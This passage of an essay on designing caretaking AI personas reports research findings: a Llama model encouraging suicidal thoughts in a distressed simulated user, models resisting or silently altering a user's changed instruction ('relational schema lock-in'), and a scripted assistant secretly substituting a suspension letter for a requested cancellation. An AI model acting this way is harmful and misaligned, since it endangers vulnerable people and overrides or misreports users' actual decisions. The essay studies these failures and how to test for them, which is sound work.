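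The models stayed near their usual role when answering coding and practical questions, but drifted from it when simulated users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation with a user in distress, Meta's Llama model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. This is a serious concern for a caretaking persona, which invites people to talk about the kind of trouble that made the models drift.

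Lu and colleagues reduced the problem with "activation capping", which limits the model's internal activity whenever it moves outside the normal range on their scale. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots...*, the method cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on standard benchmarks. The three models were not among the most advanced, and companies that build on a commercial model usually can't access its internal activity. Because capping also holds a model close to its default assistant, it might suit a nurse persona that openly remains an AI but could weaken a "mother" meant to be a different character. The experiments did not measure whether a nurse persona gradually turns into a parent, though researchers could adapt the same method to test this.

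An assistant can also be too rigid, treating what it has learned about a user as a reason to resist what he wants now. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this "relational schema lock-in". Yang had six models spend ten rounds discussing an executive's removal of an employee called Alex. The executive then changed course and asked for a letter reflecting the new decision, such as one offering Alex the job back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. Five of the models also received the same requests with no earlier conversation, and they wrote the letter every time. Of the 197 letters the six models wrote after a conversation, 71 contained unrequested changes, such as an added apology.

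Yang then tested how people respond, using an assistant with scripted replies. In an imaginary investment exercise, 360 American adults wrote a letter supporting a start-up, later decided to withdraw their money, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and did not tell them about the change. Forty-five people (75%) sent that letter, and 11 of them said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. This group was no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than people whose assistant had obeyed.

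The experiment probably overstates how easily an assistant could do this with a real decision. The money was fictional, and participants could ask for changes but couldn't edit the letter themselves. Many also weren't firmly committed to cancelling, since 43% of those who received the correct letter ended up preferring a suspension. Even so, the result shows why a persona test should check whether the final action matches the user's latest instruction, which Yang calls "faithful enactment". In March, Mr Hale might ask his app to keep pressing him about a tablet because he makes excuses. If his doctor stops the tablet in June and he tells the app to drop the reminder, the app shouldn't treat his request as another excuse.

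Some users want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code for him because he wanted to learn. He was delighted when it later refused to. He had set that rule himself, whereas an assistant that presses a user because it has decided from experience that he makes excuses does so without his permission.

Asking permission also has a drawback. In another group in Yang's experiment, the assistant first asked whether people wanted to hear its view. Only 61% of them sent a cancellation letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant wrote the letter straight away. Yang recommends saving such questions for decisions important enough to justify the interruption. A medication app could reasonably ask before it first contacts a relative, but not before every reminder.

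A company that controls its own model might try to train it to adopt the persona, but the training may work only in situations like those in the training data. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test improved its behaviour on that test but not on separate automated audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs had broader effects.

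The company should therefore keep some of its test situations out of the training. If it trains a nurse persona on conversations about missed tablets, it could test the persona with a user whose wife has just died, or one who starts calling it "Mum". It would need to rerun those tests whenever it changed the underlying model. The fall in Claude's scores for social boundaries suggests that a persona that kept its distance on one version may not on the next.
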